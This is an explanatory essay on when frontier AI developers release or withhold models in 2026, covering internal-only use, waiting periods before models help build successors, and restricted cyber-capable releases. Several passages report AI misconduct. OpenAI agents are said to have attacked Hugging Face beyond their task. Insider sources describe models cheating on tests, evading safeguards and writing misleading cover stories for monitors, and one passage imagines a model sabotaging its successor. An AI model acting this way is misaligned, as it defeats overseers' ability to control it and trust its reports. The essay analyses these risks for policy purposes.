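SSI also has to pay for its research without sales, so it depends on patient investors until it finds a way to make money. Sutskever told Patel in November 2025 that the company had raised $3 billion. He argued that its research budget was closer to its rivals' than it looked, because they spend much of their money on answering users' requests, sales staff and product features. Patel replied that by public estimates OpenAI spent $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone, more than SSI had raised in total. Sutskever said that what matters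 is how a company uses its computing power. Asked how SSI would make money, he said that it was focusing on research and that the answer would reveal itself.

When Patel asked in that interview whether SSI still intended a straight shot, Sutskever said "maybe". He still saw merit in escaping day-to-day competition, but said the company might change course because superintelligence could take a long time to build and because he had come to think that people need to see powerful AI in the world.

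Sutskever acknowledged that even a straight shot would end in a gradual release, so the plan would only postpone society's adaptation and might leave little time for it. Patel suggested that if copies of one model learned different jobs across the economy and pooled what they learned, the model would in effect become superintelligent, even if it never improved its own code. Sutskever thought very rapid economic growth was possible after a broad deployment, though he found its speed hard to predict. People who had never used a weaker version would have to learn about the system while it was changing quickly.

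### Unreleased models at work

A company can use a model it hasn't released. Suppose a developer finishes a model and tells nobody. Its researchers use the model to write code and run experiments, so they finish the next model sooner. They then use that one to build a third, while the public may still be using a model older than all three.

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the use of AI to build better AI. In its full form, a model builds its successor without human involvement. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that today's AI can't do this but may be able to soon, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. People still direct the work at Anthropic, though Claude writes more than 80% of the code the company merges into its systems, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

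Many safety policies don't suit models that stay inside the company. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) points out that developers' policies have focused on testing a model before its public launch. But a model can do damage while only its developer is using it. A thief might steal it, an employee might misuse it, or it might do something nobody asked for. Focusing on tests before launch makes sense for cars and toys, because they mainly endanger the people who buy them.

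The clearest example so far is the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, which began in an internal test. OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks beyond their assigned task, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. No customer was involved, so withholding the model from the public did not protect Hugging Face.

### How far ahead the internal models are

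The public can't measure the gap between internal and public models, because it sees only the public ones. The best outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the source of the estimate that progress at the company had roughly doubled. During the 11-week assessment, METR's researchers saw scores for unreleased models and data on computing power, and interviewed about 15 employees.

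METR relied partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI developed. The index combines a model's results on many tests into one number, adjusting for each test's difficulty. Researchers can therefore compare models evaluated on different tests, including tests that are now too easy to tell the best models apart. The speed at which scores rise shows whether progress is accelerating, although a single point on the index has no everyday meaning.

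METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure was higher because it included new models that Anthropic had not yet released. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the current acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI assistance.

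Anthropic's internal models are direct evidence that the public gets an outdated picture. Blogger thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that someone who looks only at released models can still argue that Anthropic made one unusual jump and otherwise progressed at its old pace. The internal models rule that out. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three of them by code name. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October.

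Suppose that a company's best internal model is 5 index points ahead of its best public one. What this means in time depends on the pace of progress:

**gap in points = points gained per year × delay in years.**

A gap of 5 points is a delay of four months if the index rises by 15 points a year, but only two months if it rises by 30. The gap could also grow without a company becoming more secretive. A company that always releases its models four months late would be 5 points ahead of the public at the slower pace and 10 points ahead at the faster one.

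METR's measurements have serious limits. Lorica notes that METR's estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 if METR includes other companies' models. The index also favours tasks with clear answers, so it may exaggerate progress on messier work. In informal polls, staff using the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, but METR considered the polls very weak evidence. A programmer who writes code 12 times as fast may not finish a project 12 times as fast, because an experiment may still take a week to run.

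Outsiders also can't check the most important evidence. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and, according to METR, removed most of what the researchers had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended this in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, but accepted that removing them made METR's work harder to check. His reason is fair, but it applies to almost any detailed account of how AI speeds up research, and stronger evidence that progress is accelerating may be more dangerous to publish.

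The public version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report left out details that METR read in the private one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the overall figure exceeded 2. The two statements are consistent, but a reader of the public version would have been less worried. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed an early warning threshold.

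### Staff who doubt that the newest models can be released

The gap between companies' internal and public models may persist because companies can't make their best models safe enough to sell. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article based on more than two dozen sources, reports that many employees no longer believe their companies can safely release the newest models. The sources say these models are far more powerful than the public ones and that researchers have struggled to contain or control them in internal tests.

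The sources gave two technical reasons. First, developers train models by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models are better at cheating to earn the reward, sometimes by getting around safety measures. Second, developers have relied on reading the reasoning that models write down, but the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

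Some staff think the problems are fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models. There is also a debate about keeping future frontier models for internal use only. Outsiders might then benefit from products in business, science and mathematics without using the model behind them.

Mills's sources are anonymous, and worried employees are more likely than others to talk to a journalist. But the companies did not dismiss the concern. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training.

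Mills's account makes internal-only use hard to defend as a safety measure. If researchers can't tell when a model is deceiving them, it could do so while helping to build the next one.

### Two kinds of waiting period

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five principles for legislation and proposes a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. A developer would have to wait before using a much more capable new model to build later frontier models. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, the wait would start at 60 to 90 days, a qualified agency could extend it, and safety work would be exempt. Amodei also wants companies to assess the risks whenever they start using a new frontier model internally, and wants regulators to be able to block that use.

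Two days later, *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (Patel, 2026) proposed an amendment that no model should help build its successor until the public has had access to it for at least 90 days.

| Rule | When the wait begins | Length of the wait | Whether the public must have the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's voluntary experiment | When training ends | 14 days | No |
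| Amodei's proposed law | When training ends | 60 to 90 days at first | No |
| Patel's amendment | When the public gets the model | At least 90 days | Yes |

Anthropic's three unreleased models show how much these rules differ. If Anthropic finished Model 2 in mid-July, its own 14-day rule would have let the model start working on its successors at the end of the month. A 90-day wait would have delayed that work until mid-October, by which time Model 3 had finished training and Model 4 had finished or nearly finished. Under Patel's rule, Model 2 could not have helped with either one, because Anthropic still had not released it when METR published its report in November.

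Patel's rule would stop a company from using an unreleased model to build a better one, but it would not force the company to release every model. He expects the gap to widen without such a rule, because releasing a model takes work that doesn't help the company's own research. The company has to build interfaces and filters for misuse, deal with lawyers and cloud partners, and train the model for tasks such as designing slides. Releases may also become unpopular if each one threatens another group of jobs. A company that expects to earn far more from reaching superintelligence first also has less reason to care about this year's sales.

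Patel argues that public use would help developers improve alignment and alert the public and governments. Ninety days is more than enough to find many ordinary failures, since a popular chatbot has millions of conversations within hours. But it leaves a government little time to act, since even the voluntary White House accord took 70 days. A deceptive model could also behave well for 90 days. Under Patel's rule, people would reliably learn how capable the models building the next generation are, but not whether those models are safe.

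In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström thinks even Amodei's direction is wrong. He had earlier compared the industry to a car driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and he wants it to stop rather than slow down. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that recursive self-improvement takes six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level. Six waits of 14 days would add up to 84 days, and six of 90 days to about a year and a half.

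Even these totals overstate the delay, because researchers can keep working with an older model during each wait. If they work at 75% of the speed they would reach with the new one, a 14-day wait sets them back 3.5 days and a 90-day wait sets them back 22.5. Over six generations, that adds up to three weeks for the shorter wait and about four and a half months for the longer one.

### Models too dangerous for the public

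The obvious objection to Patel's rule is that it could give criminals access to dangerous models. He replies that a developer that can't trust a model with the public should trust it even less to build a more powerful one. He compares a developer that keeps such a model for internal use to someone who thinks a pit bull is too dangerous for the park and leaves it at home with the baby. He argues that before letting a model build its successor, a company must solve every problem it would have to solve before a public release.

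This argument is convincing if the danger comes from the model itself, but less so if it comes from the user. Imagine a model that always does exactly what it is told. A company could use it quite safely for research, but a terrorist could use it to design a weapon. Suppose a filter stops 999 out of 1,000 attempts to get such help. If 10,000 outsiders each tried once, about ten would succeed, whereas a single employee who tried once would almost certainly fail.

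If the model has aims of its own and makes 10,000 attempts to sabotage its successor, the same filter lets about ten through, even though no outsider has ever used the model. Mills's sources describe this kind of deception as well as misuse, so Patel's argument applies to at least some of the risks they describe.

Patel would also let companies add safeguards to the public version. In his example, Anthropic could use Mythos for its own AI research only if Fable, a related model, had also been available to the public. Released models could even refuse to do advanced AI research, so that foreign rivals couldn't use them for it during the wait.

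Blocking a model's most dangerous abilities before release makes the release safer but less informative. The public would be testing the restricted model while the company used one without those limits. If the public version refused to do AI research, people would not see the ability that matters most for recursive self-improvement. The company could make up for this by publishing how well the unrestricted model does such research, but it could do that without releasing any model.

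### Pressure to release early

Patel says developers should take as long as they need to make a model honest and to build safeguards, but his rule gives them a reason to hurry, because every day of testing before launch delays the new model's use in research. Under Amodei's version, the wait starts when training ends, so an early launch doesn't bring the next model any closer.

Suppose a company needs 60 days to test a model properly, and with those tests can start using it for research 150 days after training ends. Cutting the tests to 10 days would let it start 50 days sooner. The leading company would feel the most pressure to shorten tests when a few weeks might decide who reaches superintelligence first.

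A legislature could remove most of this incentive by requiring the company to wait at least 150 days after training ends, with the model publicly available for at least 90 of those days. The company would then gain nothing by launching before day 60. It would still lose time if its tests took longer than 60 days, so a regulator would need the power to stop a premature launch. Amodei's proposed law includes that power.

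### Rivals that don't wait

A waiting period could also help developers that ignore it. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei thinks that the leading American companies are usually within a few months of one another, and that their lead over Chinese developers is rarely more than six to 12 months. If a 90-day wait sets the leader back 22.5 days, as in the earlier example, a six-month lead is gone after eight generations of models. But if a new model would triple the speed of research, the leader loses 60 days by working without it for 90, and the lead is gone after three generations. The rule therefore delays the leader most when AI is best at improving itself, which is also when Amodei and Patel most want it to apply.

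Amodei still supports limits. He wants the United States to restrict exports of advanced chips, limit China's remote access to data centres and seek an agreement with China on safety. He opposes a complete pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi agrees that the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, and would go further than Amodei on this point.

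Patel's amendment makes the problem of rivals harder in one respect, because once a model is public, other companies can train their own models on its answers, as Anthropic says three Chinese developers did with Claude. They could do this for 90 days before the model's developer was allowed to. A model that refuses to do AI research would still answer questions about mathematics, programming and many other subjects, and these answers are also useful for training. Amodei's version keeps the model secret during the wait, so rivals have much less to copy.

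Patel expects the rule to make racing less intense among companies that all obey it. That is plausible, because a company couldn't turn a small lead into a large one by secretly using each new model right away. The rule would have this effect only if each company believed that the others were obeying it.

### Checking compliance

Nobody outside Anthropic can verify its 14-day rule. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that the company decides for itself which work counts as safety research and is therefore exempt. The distinction is hard to draw because a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may both improve its alignment and make it better at writing code for the next model.

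Part of Patel's rule is easier to check, because everyone can see when a model becomes available. Outsiders still couldn't see whether a hidden model had helped develop its successor, or whether the released version was nearly as capable as the internal one, since a company could release a much weaker version under the same name. To find out, an inspector would have to give both versions the same tests and look at records of how staff had used the internal one.

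Amodei wants every frontier company to host outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's, much as banks host supervisors. Anthropic and OpenAI promised to do this in September, but thezvi says the evaluators have not received full access because the companies want to protect their trade secrets. METR's assessment of Anthropic is an encouraging precedent, since the METR researchers saw most of the data they asked for. A regulator would need similar access, without the company having the right to remove evidence from the regulator's report.

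Some critics distrust the regulator more than the companies. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of an AI video company, complained that Amodei says a lot about aligning AI and nothing about aligning the officials who could stop it. He also thinks the largest companies would write the rules to suit themselves, Freedom Bunker reports. A fixed 90-day period would leave officials less discretion than one they could extend, but it would be less useful if they discovered during the wait that a model was dangerous.

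### Secret capability and power

A company that keeps its best model to itself has an advantage that nobody else can judge. It might use an AI that its competitors and its government don't know exists to find flaws in other companies' software, predict markets or plan a lobbying campaign. This can matter even if the company has no plan to seize power. It only has to keep using its best model without selling it, and each decision to do so may look sensible.

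One benefit Patel lists for his rule is preventing an extreme concentration of power inside the leading company. A rival or government with the same model could at least learn what the model can do and prepare. With a straight shot, by contrast, a single company might become the most powerful organisation in the world before anyone outside knew how close it was. Sutskever told Patel that he expects several companies to build superintelligence at about the same time. He also said that it would help if someone could cap the power of the strongest systems, but that he did not know how to do it.

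But releasing a model doesn't make everyone equally powerful. thezvi quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford as saying that AI companies use roughly 10,000 times as much computing power on their models as ordinary users do. The figure is loose, but a company that can run a million copies of a model has a large advantage over a customer who can afford a hundred. Wide release does much more to even out what people know about AI than what they can do with it.

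Governments could also learn about a secret model without a public release. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, discusses the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the atomic bomb. Congress knew very little about its existence or purpose. Saunders accepts that the risk of leaks can justify some secrecy, but thinks the bar for keeping a legislature uninformed should be extremely high. When a risk affects the whole world, he would ideally also involve other countries and the public.

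Congress could begin by demanding the evidence that METR was not allowed to publish. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that it subpoena Anthropic, and thezvi supports the idea. Legislators would then learn how fast the company is progressing without giving criminals a dangerous model or rivals anything to copy. But they would still depend on Anthropic to explain what its model can do, and any AI they could use to check the explanation would be months older than that model.

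## Releasing to selected users first

A developer that thinks a model is too dangerous for the public can still share it with the people who would have to defend against it. A bank that gets a model for finding security flaws six months before criminals have anything similar can spend those months fixing its software. The bank would lose that head start if the developer released the model widely, and it couldn't prepare if the developer kept the model secret.

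### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, calls this head start an "adaptation buffer", the time between an ability's first appearance in a frontier model and its wide availability. During that time, people know what criminals will soon be able to do, and before the attacks begin they can go through the adaptation cycle that Bernardi and colleagues describe.

Toner argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that the buffer always ends. Training the best model gets more expensive each year, but matching any fixed level of ability gets cheaper. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often be done on a gaming chip only a couple of years later. She imagines a world in which nuclear weapons need less and less uranium. At first, governments could watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large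 plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. Trying to keep a dangerous AI ability from criminals forever would likewise become more invasive and less effective, though delaying its spread can still be worthwhile.

Toner suggests that developers could lengthen the buffer by keeping the newest models private for a while, or that researchers could lengthen it by predicting dangerous abilities earlier, so that preparation starts sooner. The second way doesn't require anyone to withhold a model. Many of the defences she has in mind, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment, don't use AI, so a government could start on them after a warning, without access to the model.

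### Who got the models in 2026

Anthropic tried this on a large scale with Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced on 7 April 2026. *Project Glasswing* describes the programme as a "head start" for defenders and names launch partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. In June it added about 150 more from over 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare organisations, according to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Each had to meet security requirements before joining.

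| Model | Date in 2026 | Who could use its most dangerous abilities | What the public could use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April | About 50 organisations, then about 150 more | Nothing |
| Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | 9 June | Glasswing partners, through Mythos 5 | Fable 5, the same model with stricter safeguards |
| GPT-6 Astra | Announced 1 September | A small group of testers, including the US government | Astra without its most advanced cyber features |
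| GPT-6 Cyber | 5 November | A limited number of security customers | Nothing |

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, released to two groups of users. Separate AI systems called classifiers check Fable 5's conversations for requests about hacking, biology or chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model. Flagged requests go to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and users are notified. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Mythos 5 does not have this restriction on cybersecurity requests.

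OpenAI split Astra in a similar way. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that Astra was the first model OpenAI had rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, access would widen from the first testers to Daybreak Blue, the defensive tier of its security programme. GPT-6 Cyber went first to Daybreak Red, the tier for customers who test systems by attacking them.

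Google also restricted access to Gemini 4 Argon when it announced the model on 30 September, as 9to5Google reported in *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model* (2026). However, a company may limit a launch because it lacks the computing power to serve everyone, rather than to give defenders a head start. Anthropic limited how long subscribers could use Fable 5 at no extra cost for this reason.

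### The suspension in June

Fable 5 had been public for three days when the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using it and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone's access to both models. Willison (2026) quotes the company's complaint that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's account of the cause. Researchers at Amazon had got around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify several software flaws, and in one case to write code demonstrating an attack. Anthropic found that weaker models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws, and concluded that the method had not given access to Mythos's special abilities. It still trained a new classifier that blocks the method more than 99% of the time, but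 also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often.

On 26 June, the government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) put the number at about 100. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Even the first group had lost access to the newer model for two weeks, more than a tenth of a four-month buffer. Anthropic said the order did not affect its other models, so the partners may have been able to go back to Mythos Preview.

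The split between Fable 5 and Mythos 5 depends on the classifiers working. If someone found a reliable way around all of them, the public would immediately have Mythos 5 and there would be no buffer. Anthropic said that outside testers had found no such method in more than 1,000 hours, but that Britain's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short test.

### Finding flaws and repairing them

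Criminals with a similar model may later find a flaw that at first only defenders know about. The head start is useful only if somebody repairs the software and users install the repair.

*Project Glasswing* (2026), an Anthropic update from 22 May, reported that Anthropic and its partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first weeks. One was in wolfSSL, a security library that billions of devices use. An attacker could have used the flaw to create a fake bank website that looked entirely legitimate to visitors. The library's maintainers have since fixed it.

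Most of the other flaws that Anthropic reported in open-source software don't have a known fix. The May figures below come from a copy of Anthropic's public dashboard (Coopersmith, 2026), and the November figures come from Anthropic (2026). Both include flaws of every severity found by any Claude model.

| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
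| Flaws fixed, as far as Anthropic knew | 97 | 629 |
| Share fixed | 6% | 12% |

Between these dates, Anthropic reported more than six flaws for every one that maintainers fixed. Many of the reports were recent, so the older ones are a fairer measure. Even if all 629 fixes were for flaws reported by 22 May, 61% of the flaws reported by that date would still have had no known fix more than five months later.

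The real backlog is smaller than the table suggests, because some reports are duplicates or don't need a fix. The security company VulnCheck counted more than 1,600 duplicates in Anthropic's ledger of findings. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that the curl project, which maintains a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports, confirmed six as minor and had yet to assess the other nine. Maintainers still spend time on the reports they reject.

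VulnCheck counts only the 217 fixes marked in the ledger. It found just 15 new fixes between 8 September and 2 November, while the count on Anthropic's dashboard rose from 421 to 629. VulnCheck has traced 442 officially catalogued flaws to Anthropic, so the ledger may well be incomplete. Neither count is evidence that repair is keeping up.

Volunteers maintain much of this software. Tom's Hardware's *Modern software is built on the backs of low-paid maintainers* describes a list of 23 critical open-source projects, 11 of which have only one or two maintainers. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reports because they needed more time to write fixes.

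Organisations that own their code have done much better. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser and fixed them all. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* describes six flaws that Poland's cyber agency found in router software with the help of OpenAI's models. The manufacturer released fixes, and the agency confirmed that they stopped the attacks it had observed. This confirmation is stronger evidence than a count of patches.

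Publicly available models can lead to more repairs than restricted ones. In May, Anthropic reported that business customers had used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. By November, open-source maintainers had fixed only 629 of the flaws Anthropic had reported. The flaws the businesses fixed may have been less serious, and companies can change their own code without waiting for a volunteer. But it seems many organisations would benefit more from using an ordinary model on their own software than from waiting for access to the best one.

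Writing a fix has also become cheap. OpenAI used GPT-6 Cyber to look for flaws in Linux, the operating system on most servers, and prepared patches for 948 potential issues. The work cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per issue, according to a TechCrunch report cited in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. That article also cites a CyberScoop report that the software's owners had patched the flaws. If so, a developer that pays for both the search and the fixes can avoid some of the delay.

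### Why partial repair may not be enough

Suppose a company's software has 100 flaws, any one of which would let an attacker in, and an attacker has a 20% chance of finding each. The attacker will almost certainly find at least one. If the company repairs 90, the chance is still about 89% (1 − 0.8^10). If it repairs 99, the chance falls to 20%. Most of the benefit comes from the last few repairs, so a buffer that ends when 90% of the flaws are repaired may leave the company almost as exposed as before.

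Real attacks often need to exploit several flaws in a row, so repairing one flaw can stop the whole attack. Defenders can also start with the flaws that are easiest to find. Both of these make partial repair more useful than it is in this example.

VulnCheck found that attackers had used only two of the 442 flaws it traced to Anthropic, and took this as a sign that the company had exaggerated the danger. But the low number could also mean that the head start worked, and defenders repaired the flaws before criminals found them.

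### How long the buffer lasts

The open-weight lag is the time the best open-weight models take to catch up with the best closed ones. Epoch AI put it at about four months in 2026, and the UK AI Security Institute put it at four to seven months for cyber tasks. Developers can't restrict access to an open-weight model, so the lag is a reasonable estimate of the buffer. Anthropic was more optimistic about its own case, saying in June that it expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within six to 12 months.

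The software industry's convention for disclosing flaws gives a rough idea of how long repair takes. Someone who discovers a flaw normally keeps the details private for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a fix comes out, so that users have time to install it. Anthropic says a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks to fix on average. At that speed, repair takes about 59 days, including 45 for installation. If the fix takes the full 90 days, the total is 135 days.

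The table shows how long defenders can spend looking for flaws if they want to finish repairing them before the buffer ends.

| Length of the buffer | Time left to find flaws, if repair takes 59 days | Time left to find flaws, if repair takes 135 days |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 63 days | None (13 days too late) |
| 7 months | 154 days | 78 days |
| 12 months | 306 days | 230 days |

Four months is enough for a well-staffed company that starts at once, but not for a slow one. The quick figure is optimistic for open-source software, where most of Anthropic's reports from May still had no known fix in November. Installation can also take much longer than 45 days, for example on devices without automatic updates.

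A four-month buffer starting at the announcement of Mythos Preview would have ended in early August, and a seven-month one in early November. These dates are only a guide, because the lag was measured across many tests, and an open-weight model may match a particular ability earlier or later.

How long the buffer lasts also depends on what other developers release. OpenAI had a model with critical hacking abilities less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. OpenAI restricted those abilities too, but if it had released them to everyone, Anthropic's caution would have had little further benefit. The problem is harder in biology, because a vaccine needs trials and factories, while a company can copy a software fix to a million computers in a day.

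### Who gets protected

Companies that restrict access decide who can prepare. Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Its 200 or so partners are at most about one in a thousand of those. Anthropic chose many of them because other organisations depend on their software, so one repair can protect millions of people outside the programme. It estimated that for most of the partners it added in June, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

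This works less well for organisations with unusual or outdated software. A small water company may run a control system that no large partner uses, and may have nobody to install a fix. OpenAI's *Daybreak for frontline defenders* is meant to address this with $1 billion of subsidised access over six months for water systems, electricity grids, local governments, community banks and similar users. But it starts with the United States, and the organisations that regained Mythos 5 first in June were also American. Organisations in poorer countries may have to wait longest.

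Even fixes for software flaws can reach selected customers first. Infosecurity Magazine's *Red Hat’s Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities* reports that IBM and Red Hat fixed more than 400 previously unknown flaws in widely used Java software through a programme called Lightwell, whose early adopters include Goldman Sachs, Visa and other large financial companies. Help Net Security's *Java library vulnerabilities* (2026) explains that everyone else has to wait for the public version of a fix. Publishing it can then help attackers, who can compare the old and new code to find the flaw.

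Some security researchers complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage, because attackers can use open-weight models without safeguards. Restrictions hurt defenders this way whenever criminals already have tools that are nearly as good. Developers should therefore widen access as criminals' tools catch up, and Anthropic and OpenAI both say they plan to.

### Checking the results and protecting a lead

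Outsiders find it hard to judge a model they can't use. In June, the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that something about Anthropic's data seemed "fishy", because the company had found so many flaws and maintainers had fixed so few. *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier, 2026) called the company's refusal to release details a big problem. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI declined to name the organisations testing Astra's full cyber abilities. Outsiders therefore can't check whether it chose them well.

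Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details, since publishing an unrepaired flaw would help criminals. Its ledger partly solves this by giving a hash for each finding, which is a short code computed from the full description. Nobody can work out the description from the code, but once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can check that the two match and confirm that the company had written it by the date it published the code. Outsiders still have to wait to learn whether the flaw was real and serious.

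Restriction can also protect a company's commercial lead, because rivals find it harder to copy a model they can't easily access. The company therefore has a commercial interest in its own decision about when a model is safe enough to release, which is a reason to let an independent body review that decision.

The aid to defenders is also partly marketing. When Anthropic launched Glasswing, it committed up to $100 million in credits for its model and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. The credits pay mostly for finding flaws, but by May Anthropic itself was saying that there were too few people to check and repair them. More money for maintainers would probably have done more for security.

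### Public understanding and stronger models

Restricted access mainly improves practical defences. It can also help governments, since officials who have used a model know more about what they are regulating. OpenAI has given its cyber models to the EU's cyber agency and to national agencies in France, Germany and Poland. Anthropic has promised the US government early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security.

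The public learns much less from a release to selected users, because people who can't use Mythos have to rely on what Anthropic and its partners tell them about it. Fable 5 reduces this problem, because anyone can use the model for most other purposes. Someone who watches it do a week of programming in an afternoon will learn something about where AI is going. But the classifiers hide the abilities that would worry people most, so the public still has to learn about those from published results, such as OpenAI's for GPT-6 Cyber.

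Toner doesn't claim that adaptation buffers would work against superintelligence. She is much less confident that people could adapt to machines more capable than they are, because they have no experience of doing so. If AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, she is pessimistic even about defending against human misuse. If a new dangerous ability appeared every four months and each took a year to defend against, defenders would have to work on three at once.

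Repaired software could still slow down an AI that tried to break into other systems, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. But a stronger model may find flaws that a weaker one missed. Months after Mozilla fixed the 271 flaws it found with Mythos Preview, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Cyber had found at least 81 new ones in Firefox. Some may have been in code that Mozilla had added since, but fixing the flaws that one model finds evidently doesn't make a browser safe from later models.

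## How developers weigh release against delay

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta have each published rules on when to hold a model back. Such rules require little sacrifice from a company until it has a dangerous model ready to sell. OpenAI reached that point several times in the second half of 2026, so outsiders can compare its promises with its decisions.

### The written rules

OpenAI's rules are in its Preparedness Framework, whose April 2025 version covers three kinds of ability: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves AI. It has two danger levels, High and Critical. A High model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and a Critical model could open new ones. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI has to put sufficient safeguards in place before it releases a High model,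 and while it is still developing a Critical one.

A model that reaches the Critical level can still be released. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model to reach that level in cybersecurity and the most capable model it had broadly deployed. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it on 3 September with stronger protections.

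| Developer | Main reason it gives for releasing AI | What can stop a release | What happens if rivals are less careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Society and the company learn from each level of ability before the next | Insufficient safeguards at the High or Critical level | OpenAI may lower its own requirements, under conditions |
| Anthropic | Sales pay for safety research and give the company influence | Its own assessment of the risk | It no longer promises to pause unless it has a significant lead |
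| Google DeepMind | To make AI helpful to everyone | A safety case that its governance bodies find inadequate | It may not adopt some measures unless others adopt similar ones |
| Meta | To give each person a superintelligence for their own aims | Significant help towards a catastrophic attack, if Meta can't reduce the risk | No clause on competitors, but the top risk level covers only models that would "uniquely enable" an attack |

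A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The table's rules for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta date from 2025, and companies revise them. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its rules after the attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI's clause on competitors lets it lower its requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

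Suppose a rival's filter lets through 10% of requests for help with an attack, while OpenAI's lets through 0.1%. A criminal who can use only one model will choose the rival's, so OpenAI's stricter filter protects hardly anyone. OpenAI could let through 9% and still be more protective than the rival. But a criminal who can try both models has about a 10% chance of getting help from at least one if OpenAI keeps its strict filter (1 − 0.9 × 0.999), and about an 18% chance if OpenAI relaxes it (1 − 0.9 × 0.91). The condition about overall risk ought to prevent this, though OpenAI itself decides whether it has met that condition.

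The reasoning behind the clause also applies only to misuse. If a model might pursue its own aims, it is no less dangerous when another company has released an unsafe model.

### Anthropic's bet on influence

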